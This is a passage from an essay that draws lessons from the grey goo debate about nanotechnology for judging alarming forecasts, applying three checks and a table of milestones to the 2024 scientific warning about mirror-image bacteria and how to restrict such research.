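The way promoters describe a technology can also create problems. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, argues that nanotechnology's advocates attracted investment by claiming that matter had unique properties at the nanoscale, and that this claim then created difficulties for regulatory practice. If a powder is valuable because it behaves unlike anything else, a regulator has reason to ask whether the usual safety tests still apply to it. Similarly, Drexler came to regret the name "grey goo" because it shaped people's response as well as attracting their attention.

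Labels can hide effects too. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* points out that companies sell televisions containing nanocrystals without using the word "nano". Anyone monitoring "nanotechnology" as a single subject would miss many of its products, so it is better to track specific materials and the people exposed to them. For the same reason, studies of "AI" in general may reveal less than studies of companion apps or software agents.

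### Three checks

The histories of nanotechnology and AI suggest a few questions to ask about the next alarming forecast:

1. **Are the claims about capability, date and hazard each supported?** Joy's forecast about assemblers had an argument from physics for the capability, one physicist's report for the date, and an untested calculation for the hazard.
2. **Who would want to build the dangerous version?** Manufacturers had no use for a machine that forages in the wild, but almost every customer wants a more capable AI.
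3. **What would raise or lower the concern?** Critics and supporters of Drexler could have agreed in 2000 that placing carbon atoms reliably would be an important step. Without such an agreement, the Ottawa results of 2025 and 2026 changed few people's minds.

These questions would not have helped anyone predict AI companionship, because they start from a danger someone has already described. They do help people decide how seriously to take a warning, and scientists have recently issued one that closely resembles the warning about grey goo.

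### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could be catastrophic and that nobody should create one. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes mirror biology as still in its infancy.

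The case that mirror bacteria are possible is stronger than Drexler's case for assemblers. Chemistry works almost identically for a molecule and its mirror image, so an exact reflection of a working bacterium should also work if it has suitable food. The design already exists, whereas nobody has a complete design for an assembler. But scientists have no way to build the first mirror cell. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu in China made a mirror version of a large enzyme and used it to produce the RNA parts of a mirror ribosome, but they were still far from making a ribosome that could produce proteins. When the warning appeared, nobody had built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts.

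The date is much less certain. The 38 scientists thought that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Like the nanotechnologists, they had no measured trend they could use to calculate a year. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect mirror life to become possible eventually. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that it was still "strictly hypothetical" in July 2026.

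The claim that mirror bacteria would be dangerous rests on the fact that immune cells and digestive enzymes have parts that fit molecules of the usual handedness, as a right hand fits a right-hand glove. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. If nothing could stop it, it would not need to grow unusually fast to do harm.

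Scientists can test part of this without making anything alive. In 1993 Howard Dintzis and colleagues injected mice with a small protein or its mirror image. Only the natural protein provoked a strong antibody response. But the body might detect a whole mirror bacterium in ways that don't apply to a single protein. A mirror bacterium might also starve, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who issued the warning replied that it could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, or make its own food from sunlight and carbon dioxide.

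Hardly anyone seems to want the finished organism. The biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been trying to make a mirror cell herself and gave it up. In the nanotechnology dispute, by contrast, the chemists closest to the subject mostly rejected the warning. But many people want mirror molecules, because the body breaks them down slowly and they could make long-lasting medicines. Drug companies might therefore pay for many of the steps towards a mirror bacterium without intending to build one. The intermediate steps towards an assembler never had customers like these. And because a bacterium copies itself, one laboratory that ignored the warning would be enough to cause the harm.

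Sensible milestones would cover each of these uncertainties:

| Uncertainty | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build one? | A mirror ribosome that makes proteins, or an ordinary bacterium built from non-living parts | Mirror parts that repeatedly fail to work together |
| Could it feed itself outdoors? | Ordinary bacteria that thrive in soil or seawater on nutrients without handedness | Evidence that such nutrients are too scarce |
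| Would bodies resist it? | More mirror molecules that provoke no immune response | Immune cells that destroy particles coated with mirror molecules |
| Will anyone try? | A funded project to make a mirror cell | An enforced ban in the countries with the necessary laboratories |

Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms, which would help people enforce a ban or notice an escape. But as Finney and McCluskey argued about grey goo, detecting a replicator is not the same as stopping it. People would still need a way to treat infections and to remove the bacteria from a forest.

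Prevention therefore matters more for mirror bacteria, and it is unusually inexpensive now. No industry sells them, so they have not reached the stage at which Collingridge expected control to become expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also found that governments have managed dangers from research more easily than dangers from products already in use. In October 2026 *The Economist* called for limits to be set before the technology exists, according to Life.ru's *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить всё живое* (2026).

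It is hard to decide how much of this research to ban. A ban on mirror bacteria would hinder medicine very little, because chemists can make mirror molecules without living cells. A ban on mirror ribosomes would hinder it more, since a working one might make those molecules much more cheaply, but the ban would also stop work on one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Whether that ban is sensible depends on how many difficult steps toward a mirror cell would remain after a mirror ribosome, and biologists can investigate that before anyone builds one.
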